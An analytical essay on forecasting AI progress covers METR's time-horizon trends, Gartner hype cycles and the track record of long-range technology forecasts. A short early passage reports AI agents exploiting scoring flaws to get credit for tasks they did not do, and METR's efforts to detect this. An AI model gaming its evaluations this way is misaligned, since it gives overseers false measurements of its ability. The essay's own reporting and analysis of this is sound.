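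Saturation also makes the measurements less precise. By February 2026 even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If an agent succeeds at almost every task, the test can't show whether its horizon is 15 hours or 60. This makes the latest point on the chart unreliable, but it doesn't mean AI is less capable. Adding longer tasks helps, but every change of tasks also changes the measure a little, as the fall from 165 to 131 days showed.

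Cheating could distort the trend more. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program and get credit for a task they haven't done. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning found many such cases. METR now searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people check them before changing any scores. Undetected cheating inflates the horizon, so if newer models cheat more, or hide it better, the trend will look steeper than it is. But to account for the difference between a 131-day and a 196-day doubling time, the factor by which undetected cheating inflates the horizon would have to nearly double every year.

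### Messier work

METR acknowledges that most jobs don't come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result. The times it records for humans are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project well.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by comparing extrapolated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about the work their models do inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

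These ratios are less solid than they appear. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons, so the comparison isn't with METR's own measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, because even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon if more than a fifth of employees' requests can't be done as written. Naam's post responds to both criticisms, among others.

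If the factor of 33 is correct, though, and stays constant, real work is about 22 months behind the benchmark at a 131-day doubling time. That would be awkward for the two-year project but would hardly justify planning for 2045. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, which gives some support to the idea of a constant gap. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the relevant doubling time is longer than METR's and the delay keeps increasing. People with short timelines should take this objection most seriously, even though four months is a short period and employees may have given the models harder work as they improved.

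The gap could plausibly grow because of how models are trained. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It works well there because a program can check the answer. It's harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

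Several recent tests found weaknesses of this kind:

- METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff did not consider a single one useful, as Newsroom America reports.
- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%.
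- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The last result fits TasteVal quite well, since TasteVal gives the model a research problem and tests only how it would investigate it. A model could beat the experts on TasteVal and still waste a laboratory's time on problems that don't matter.

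All of these tests show low ability, but that doesn't mean ability is growing slowly. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests improvement, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. For now, planners have good trend data on work that a program can mark, but hardly any on work that requires judgement.

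### When exponential growth ends

No exponential continues forever. METR found that a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises ever faster, both fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential did. A logistic curve, which eventually levels off, is harder to rule out. Its early part looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR had seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a good reason not to name a date for the slowdown, but it is weak evidence about whether one will come in 2028.

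The objection that the trend may slow is useful only if it explains why. One possible reason is that the trend has relied on fast-growing spending on chips, which may not continue. Another is that companies may already have made the easy gains from reinforcement learning. If so, the 131-day doubling time reflects a temporary burst, and the older seven-month doubling time is a better guide.

There is also reason to expect growth to speed up, because AI now does some of the research. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks this probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check this properly because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

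Davidson takes the doubling in speed as evidence against the strictest economic models, in which extra research labour achieves little without extra chips. But Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, since automated researchers, like human ones, need chips for their experiments.

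## How often technologies follow the hype cycle

In 2024 the economics commentator Noah Smith predicted that AI would be "just like every other technology". He expected companies to pay for a giant build-out, followed by a huge bust when people realised they didn't know how to use AI productively, and then a slow revival. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) quotes Smith as an example of how people in the industry think. His forecasts of a bust and a revival are both reasonable if most technologies do follow the hype cycle.

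Some famous technologies followed the hype cycle. Britain's railway mania ended in a crash, after which the railway companies used the money they had raised to build the network. The dotcom crash brought down 135 big internet companies, but telecoms firms had already paid for the fibre-optic cables that the internet later needed. Technologies that didn't follow the cycle are just as easy to think of. The Economist points out that cloud computing, solar power and social media spread fairly steadily, without a general bust. Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet around blockchains), 3D printers for the home and carbon nanotubes went through excitement and disappointment but haven't recovered. Planners need to know how common each outcome is, but few people have tried to count.

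### Following technologies from chart to chart

Gartner has published hype cycles since 1995, so the obvious test is to track each technology through the old charts. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for an analysis of this kind, found nothing useful, and did his own. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reproduces the start of his article.

Mullany used Gartner's annual chart of emerging technologies, which had listed more than 200 technologies over the years. More than 50, or about a quarter, appeared only once, and few of the others moved along the curve as the model predicts. Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, while emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had looked almost finished but took decades longer to mature.

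The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again. These are rough estimates. The article doesn't give the number of technologies or define widespread adoption, and it quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania warning that this is "vibe-based data".

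Dedehayir and Steinert tested the timing as well. They followed 46 energy technologies across Gartner's charts and calculated how many of the five stages each one moved through in a year. The average was 0.23, or more than four years per stage. At that speed the whole cycle would take 5 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 22 years, whereas Gartner's early guide gave five to eight years for a normal technology. The 22 years is an extrapolation, because Gartner dropped most of the 46 technologies before they reached the last stages.

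Energy may be an unfair test because new power plants take years to build, while a software company can release a new version every week. Generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) has moved faster. The generative AI applications that Gartner had put on the slope by May 2026 went from the first stage to the fourth in three and a half years, counting from ChatGPT's release. That is about 0.86 stages a year, nearly four times the energy rate.

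But this hardly makes the model useful for forecasting, because a planner would have to know in advance whether the cycle will take six years or 22. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025), which supports the model, suggests that quickly adopted technologies may complete the cycle "within months or even weeks". If a cycle can last anywhere from a few weeks to two decades, almost any technology's history will fit the model.

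### What case studies have found

Other researchers have studied individual technologies more closely. Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed this literature and found 23 published results. The original researchers claimed that nine were hype cycles, but after re-reading the evidence, Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four.

Four out of 23 is 17%, close to The Economist's figure of one fifth, but the samples are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence. Researchers presumably choose technologies with a reputation for hype, which would make 17% too high. But a study that stops after a few years can miss a later recovery, which would make 17% too low.

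The model does have defenders. Shi and Herniman treat hype cycles as a real phenomenon that lacks a good theory. In one study they cite, Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found indications of hype-cycle dynamics in all three technologies the study covered. The model's best-known success was in 1999, when a Gartner analyst used the chart to predict the dotcom bust.

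These are good reasons to think that enthusiasm for new technologies comes in waves. Dedehayir and Steinert don't dispute that, and suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop. But somebody planning for a slump and a revival also needs to know that a fall will come, roughly when, and whether the technology will recover. Gartner's analysts correctly predicted the dotcom bust, but that is weak evidence without a list of the other busts they expected.

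It would be more useful to know why some technologies have a deep trough and others don't. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examines internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones. It concludes that hype patterns "vary a lot", and argues that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact.

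In AI, for example, investors could lose faith in one company while still believing in the technology. A failure that seemed to discredit the method all the leading companies use would do much more damage. This idea is plausible and gives planners something to watch for. But van Lente and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards a theory, and three cases can't show how often each pattern occurs.

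An analysis of 151 technologies seems to contradict all of this. Truong cites it as showing that most of them go through all five stages before reaching widespread acceptance. If that were right, it would be by far the best evidence for the hype cycle.

*Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), the source of the analysis, set out to rank the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, using six kinds of index. Augmented reality came first, followed by human augmentation and quantum computing. The abstract reports no test of whether technologies pass through the stages in order. Truong's version is also hard to reconcile with the ranking, since quantum computing was far from widespread acceptance in 2017. Ten years is a short time for 151 technologies to complete a cycle. At Dedehayir and Steinert's rate, a technology would move through only 2.3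 stages in that time. The citation therefore doesn't justify counting the 151 technologies as support for the model.

### Problems with the tests

The studies that use Gartner's charts treat its analysts' opinions as measurements. The analysts generally avoid moving a technology backwards, because that would look like admitting a mistake, although Gartner did move edge AI, which runs on local devices instead of in data centres, forward in 2023 and back again in 2024. Less experienced analysts also tend to move technologies forward every year whether or not anything has changed. Both habits should make technologies appear to follow the curve more often than they actually do, yet few appear to follow it.

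Other Gartner practices can make the hype cycle look less accurate than it is. Its analysts have introduced a three-year limit on how long a technology can stay on a chart, to make room for new ones, so anyone who treats a disappearance as a failure will count too many failures. For example, Gartner abruptly dropped "big data" from its chart in the mid-2010s, but companies continued to collect data.

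A technology can also leave one chart and continue on another. Gartner publishes more than 130 hype cycles a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. Mullany followed only the emerging-technologies chart, so some of the 50 or more technologies that appeared on it only once may have moved to other charts.

The success rate also depends on how researchers classify technologies that merge into others. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst explains that when a technology leaves the curve, the firm asks whether it went away, became obsolete or "fold[ed] into something else". Speech recognition is now a feature of phones, cars and chatbots, and few people shop for it separately. One researcher could decide that it completed its own cycle, and another that it merged into several others. With a success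 rate as low as a fifth, a few dozen such decisions either way could change it a lot.

The sample also depends on which technologies Gartner thinks will interest its clients. Gartner left out the smartphone, one of the most important consumer technologies of the period, and The Economist's counts can't include successes that Gartner never charted. Informal arguments overcount successes instead, because people remember the railways and the internet because they recovered. Somebody who reasons from those two cases will be far too confident that a bust leads to a revival.

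More importantly for AI safety, none of these tests measures capability. A technology might spend ten years in the trough because it isn't improving, or because it is improving but is still too expensive for most buyers. Its path across the charts would look the same either way.

### Where Gartner has placed AI

Gartner's hype cycle showed generative AI passing the peak in 2024. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) reports that a year later it had begun to decline toward the trough. Companies had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of the people in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return. The Financial Times' *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'* described the technology as sliding into the trough three years after ChatGPT's launch.

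In 2026 the placements became harder to summarise. Digital Today, citing The Register, reported in May that Gartner had assessed 30 generative AI technologies and found none on the plateau, although several kinds of application were on the slope. By July, Gartner expected virtual assistants and other generative AI applications to reach the plateau soon, according to its *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI*. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* placed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, at the peak.

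| Date | Technology | Gartner's placement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Generative AI | Past the peak |
| 2025 | Generative AI | Heading into the trough |
| January 2026 | AI in general | In the trough throughout 2026 |
| May 2026 | Coding assistants, graphics and video generators, summarising tools | On the slope |
| 2026 | AI agents | At the peak |

So someone who expects a slump and someone who expects a recovery could both cite Gartner in the same year. Gartner's categories also overlap, since most of today's AI agents are language models connected to software tools. A company that replaces its coding assistant with a coding agent moves from a technology Gartner places on the slope to one it places at the peak, even though the new product is probably more capable.

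AI adoption looked weak in August 2024. The Economist cited Census Bureau data showing that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year, and that roughly the same share intended to do so in the coming months. Share prices of the Western firms leading the AI boom had dropped by 10% in a month. An observer could easily have concluded that the trough had begun.

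In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) searched public data from around the world for signs of disillusionment with generative AI: declines in venture capital investment, start-up creation, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. According to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary by Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, they found strong growth overall, although media attention fluctuated. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, perhaps because students were on holiday, then rose again as companies released better models.

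The researchers suggest that generative AI may skip parts of the curve because AI companies offered it free to individuals, while Gartner drew the curve for corporate buyers. This makes sense, since people could try ChatGPT on the day they heard of it, without waiting for their employer to run a trial. But the researchers call their work exploratory, and some of their indicators are poor tests of whether expectations are inflated. Venture capital investment, for example, also rises during bubbles. The study is better evidence that interest had not collapsed than that the interest was justified.

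Gartner's own surveys also show little sign of retreat. One found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents by 2026 and that more than 60% expected to within two years, the most aggressive adoption plans for any emerging technology in the survey. These percentages aren't comparable with the Census Bureau's 5.1%, since the surveys asked different people different questions. Companies may also not carry out their plans, but in a slump most would be planning to buy less.

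Without an earlier figure to compare it with, "fewer than 30%" doesn't show that the chief executives' satisfaction had fallen.

Researchers who study social media disagree about whether generative AI followed the hype cycle. Truong scored the sentiment and emotion in a large set of tweets and argues that it did. Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi studied 200,000 posts from the first five months after ChatGPT's launch and found "an unusual event" that didn't follow the usual patterns, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026). Five months is too short to observe a trough. The mood on one website is also a poor guide to adoption, and an even poorer guide to what AI can do.

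### Forecasts of cancelled projects

People who expect a slump often quote Gartner's forecasts of failed projects. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept. In its October 2026 AI hype cycle, Gartner (2026) expects that before 2028 companies will cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects, whether over cost, poor risk controls or "unclear value".

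This is compatible with rapid growth, even though it sounds like a slump. Suppose that 60% of organisations try to deploy an agent, each with one project, and 40% of the projects fail. Then 36% of organisations would have a working agent, about twice the present 17%. Most large organisations would try several projects. If each ran three and the failures were independent, only about 6% of those that tried would have no working agent. Real failures aren't independent, since one badly run IT department can ruin all three projects, so the true figure would be between 6% and 40%.

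The reasons for cancelling also matter. Cost and risk controls are deployment problems that a company can have even with a very capable system. "Unclear value" is more ambiguous because it may sometimes mean that the agent didn't work, and Gartner separately judges that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses. But Gartner's total would presumably also include projects cancelled because models improved. For example, a company might spend a year building an elaborate system around one model, then scrap it because a newer model can do the job without the extra software.

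A cancellation rate is also hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary software projects, many of which fail. If 40% were normal for large corporate IT projects, the forecast would contain almost no information about AI.

### Is a slump due?

The Economist's two estimates can be combined. If a fifth of technologies go through the trough and recover, and only four in ten of those that enter the trough recover, then about half of all technologies enter it (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Out of 100 technologies:

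- 20 go into the trough and recover
- 30 go into the trough and do not recover
- 50 never go into it, either because they spread without a slump or because they fade away earlier.

On these numbers, about half of technologies slump, and fewer than half of those recover. The full sequence that Smith attributed to every technology happens in about one case out of five. In *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a Gartner analyst says that some technologies reach the trough and never come out, and expects this to happen to some of those on the AI chart.

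The rates need adjusting before they are applied to AI. The 50 technologies that avoid the trough include some that nobody was ever very excited about. People have been extremely excited about AI, so its chance of a disappointing period is probably higher than 50%. Nobody seems to have calculated the rate for technologies with a comparable peak of excitement.

Generative AI's chance of recovery should also be higher. In Gartner's model, the trough comes when very few potential users have adopted a technology, so it can easily disappear. Generative AI already had a huge number of users when Gartner moved it past the peak. It could still disappoint investors, or many of the companies now planning to deploy agents, but it is much less likely to disappear than a typical technology in the trough.

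Timing is the bigger difficulty in planning around a slump. Even if a period of disappointment with AI agents is likely, these studies don't show whether it would start in 2027 or 2032, or last one year or ten. The funder choosing between the two-year tests and the ten-year theory would need to know both.

The six-in-ten figure also depends on when one counts. The Economist notes that research interest in AI was still declining in 2020, so someone counting that year could reasonably have listed AI among the technologies that fell into the trough and did not recover.

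## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Experts often give planners dates, which the hype cycle does not. Researchers have checked several sets of old forecasts, on subjects ranging from cloning to tank shells, and counted how many came true. For forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, the share that came true ranges from 14% to 76%, so people can cite a study whether they trust expert timelines or think they are worthless.

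### The main studies

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list with the help of eight experts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each judge rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

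About 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. The rate was about 80% in computing and communications, and no other field exceeded about 50%. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business received some of the highest ratings, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining received some of the lowest.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a defence analyst's book, a US Army project and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists, each assessing only the subjects they knew, made 637 assessments. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

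Those judges asked whether something had happened by a deadline. Kott and Perconti describe a stricter test, used in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013). The predicted date could be off by at most 30% of the forecast's horizon, so something expected in ten years had to happen within seven to thirteen years. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did.

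The largest set of forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971 about the next 30 years of science and technology. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The first five surveys covered 4,320 topics, many of which appeared more than once. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), written by a member of the institute that runs the surveys, reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics to have come true, at least partly.

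*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different result for transport forecasts from the same series. It examined 167 topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys. Their accuracy was no higher than 25%, according to *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, an account by HSE University, the Russian university where the researchers work.

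| Forecasts | How far ahead | Test | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight experts' average mark | 45% |
| 81 military forecasts | 20–30 years | Army scientists, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues, shorter range | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer range | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
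| Japanese surveys, all fields | Up to 30 years | Expert panels, with partial credit | About 70% |
| Japanese surveys, transport | Up to 30 years | Independent researchers | 25% at most |

### Lenient and strict scoring

Much of this spread comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a prototype had passed its tests in any developed country, even if no army used it. That is reasonable for a study of technical progress, since armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment. But this standard is much easier to meet than common use.

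They also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "It is possible, if research goes well" to "it will be available", so a hedged guess counted as fully correct if it came true. Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. One was that air and ground vehicles would not have laser weapons in 2020, and another was that an aircraft laser would shoot down enemy aircraft. At most one of them could be right, but including forecasters with opposite views ensures that some of them get credit.

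Partial credit matters even more in the Japanese Delphi surveys. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) assessed each survey's topics about 20 years later, counting full and partial successes separately. For the first survey, 28% of topics had fully come true and 36% partly. For the fifth, the figures were 10% and 58%, so counting only full successes would cut its score from 68% to 10%.

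The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by Japan's experts. Nearly a quarter of the first survey's topics were short-range, compared with under 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also asked more often whether a technology would spread widely. That depends on society as well as engineering, and such forecasts tend to be rated "partly" correct.

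Some of those verdicts are very generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey as having come true by the end of 2009, more than five years earlier than forecast, though all thirteen only partially. One was AI that mimics the thought process in the brain, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another was an explanation of ageing that doctors could use in anti-ageing therapy.

Official scoring has not become much stricter since. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001, and again puts the share realised at about 70%, including partial successes, even though it took from the 1992 survey only topics that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. The transport researchers found a rate of 25% at most in the same three surveys. Transport also does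 badly in the official assessments, so some of the gap is due to the field, but the rest is probably due to the scoring rules. Washida and Yahata (2020) write in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* that the Japanese government's future scenarios have had low predictive value.

Vague forecasts can be scored leniently. Muehlhauser's later review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. The second is so vague that a chess computer might satisfy it, or no machine built by 2000 might. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser mainly found that he could learn very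 little from past forecasting exercises.

Mechanical rules for scoring forecasts can be just as misleading. A follow-up to the Fye study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the same researchers, treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described which antennas three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The follow-up marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The forecast was accurate, though not very ambitious.

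Assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions differ widely. Admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list of predictions behind that claim and put the figure at 7%. A separate assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 found roughly as many true as false. A follow-up on the predictions for 2019 found nearly three times as many false as true.

Nearly all of these studies also leave out the technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because failing to foresee an important weapon may harm an army as much as preparing for one that never arrives. In AI safety too, a list of forecasts could be 76% accurate and still omit the development that mattered most.

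### What a 50% hit rate is worth

Even a fair score means little without a baseline, the score someone with no special insight would have gotten. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 predicted that ten inventions would exist by 2020, and five did. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the inventions looked in 1990. The table assumes that informed people at the time judged the odds correctly and that the ten outcomes were independent.

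| Chance of each invention, as seen in 1990 | Expected successes | What five successes would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Very impressive: luck would do this well about once in 600 lists |
| 50% | 5 | Worthless: no better than tossing a coin |
| 90% | 9 | Worse than asking any informed person |

Forecasters can build an impressive record by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 bets out of 23, and Luu attributes most of these wins to taking the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have offered. This is a good way to win money and discourage nonsense, but it won't provide early warning of a big change.

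Long-range studies hardly ever have a usable baseline. Nobody polled ordinary educated people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so nobody can tell whether 45% was better or worse than common sense. Kott and Perconti mention one case where a rough check is possible. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so this is some evidence of foresight, although a sensible person in 1981 could presumably have done better than chance too.

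Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks the sceptics overstate their case. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a study commissioned from the firm Arb Research on three science fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Their fame rests on their fiction, so nobody could say that Karnofsky had picked people because their forecasts came true. Arb took predictions only from their non-fiction and also rated how difficult each one was. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

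| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Some long-range forecasts have been strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judges that Asimov looks quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and that people who think carefully about the future are at least not clueless.

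The hit rates leave out ambiguous predictions. Asimov's rate falls to 35% if those count as wrong and rises to 56% if they count as right. Scorers also don't always agree. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model re-score some of Asimov's predictions using similar rules, and its scores matched the original scores for seven out of ten.

A bigger worry is that hindsight may have biased the difficulty ratings. Asimov and Clarke both did slightly better on difficult predictions than on all predictions together, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. Arb's scorers knew how things had turned out, and the label for the top rating was "prescient, no trend to go off". They could easily have reserved "prescient" for predictions that came true. The ratings were meant to replace a baseline, so if hindsight affected them, they can't show that a hit rate near 50% was impressive.

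Karnofsky admits that there is no agreed benchmark for "fine" and that the verdict is a judgement call. He argues only that forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention even if they are no better than Asimov's. That seems right, but it is of limited use to a funder, who also needs to know roughly when transformative AI will arrive.

### Hit rates and confidence

Muehlhauser criticizes Kahn and Wiener most harshly for overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. They also gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five", to a second list of "less likely" innovations, which allows chances of up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the 100 main forecasts a higher chance than that. If so, getting only 45% of them right was a very poor result.

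Forecasters can measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 happened, they scored

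0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is far worse than saying 50% every time. With the same list and a stated chance of 45% for each innovation, they would have scored just under 0.25.

This supports Karnofsky's point that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that some of them sound foolish only because they were nearly certain. Overconfidence is relatively easy to correct. A planner who hears a futurist call something "very likely" by 2050 could treat it as about an even chance, unless the forecaster's record justifies more.

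But the second score also shows how little the list achieved, because a forecaster who gives every innovation a 45% chance hasn't separated those that will happen from those that won't. A fairer test isn't possible because Kahn and Wiener didn't give a separate probability for each item. Most old forecasts contain no probabilities to score. Muehlhauser found that forecasters who mentioned confidence at all tended to write "possibly" or "likely", which mean very different things to different readers.

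### Whether something will happen, and when

Fye and colleagues compared forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If this holds for AI, planners should ask experts whether AI will ever do a certain kind of work, but rely more on measured trends for the date, which they usually need.

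Forecasters predicted dates that were too late about as often as dates that were too early, so planners can't correct expert timelines simply by adding a few years.

Japan's surveys include forecasts that were too optimistic and others that were too cautious. Experts repeatedly predicted that a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body was about 15 to 20 years away. In 1977 they expected it by 1993. The 1982 survey gave two dates, 1999 and 2003, because the topic appeared under two fields, and by 1992 the dates were 2007 and 2011. The 2009 survey expected it by 2023. The experts were much too cautious about cloning. In a survey conducted just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015.

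Yokoo blames the cloning error partly on the Delphi method. The surveys report the median answer, so a few experts who see a breakthrough coming have little effect on the result. In the transport study, accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round to 23.4% in the second, although the second round is supposed to improve the forecasts. HSE's Olesia Maibakh suggests that feedback pressures experts to conform and suppresses unconventional estimates that may be accurate.

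Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, found that opinions in five national surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia were usually more spread out in the second round than in the first. The experts' ratings of each topic's importance also shifted systematically. These results don't fit well with a simple account in which experts conform to the group. They suggest that another round of discussion among experts won't necessarily produce a better estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

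Accuracy probably declines with distance, but not always as steeply as the fall from 38% to 14% suggests. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on political and economic questions. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead, and about 16 points on longer-range questions, mostly three to five years ahead. People answering outside their own field did about as well. Muehlhauser had expected a bigger decline, because people often cite this work to show that experts are useless beyond five years. But the results are limited evidence for somebody choosing a ten-year technology project, since five years is a shorter range and elections are not much like technologies.

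The transport study also found that experts did worst on technologies in the middle stages of development, when companies were first putting them to practical use or making initial improvements. They did much better on early research and on technologies that were already spreading. The researchers think this is because several similar technologies may compete in the middle stages, and economics often decides which one survives. For example, experts found it hard to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen cars.

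AI agents may be at a similar stage now. If so, forecasts of which AI products will succeed deserve extra skepticism. The finding applies less to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, since battery and hydrogen cars both worked.

### Why computing did better

Other studies support Albright's finding that computing forecasts did best. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. In Japan, forecasts about information technology scored high on full realisation, while those about transport and energy scored low on realisation overall.

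Kahn and Wiener's list suggests that computing was easier to forecast, not that its forecasters were more skilful. The same two people compiled all 100 forecasts, and they were right about 80% of the time in computing but less than half the time in the other fields. Expertise is unlikely to explain the difference. Kahn made his name in nuclear strategy, yet two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about the peaceful use of nuclear explosives and defence against ballistic missiles.

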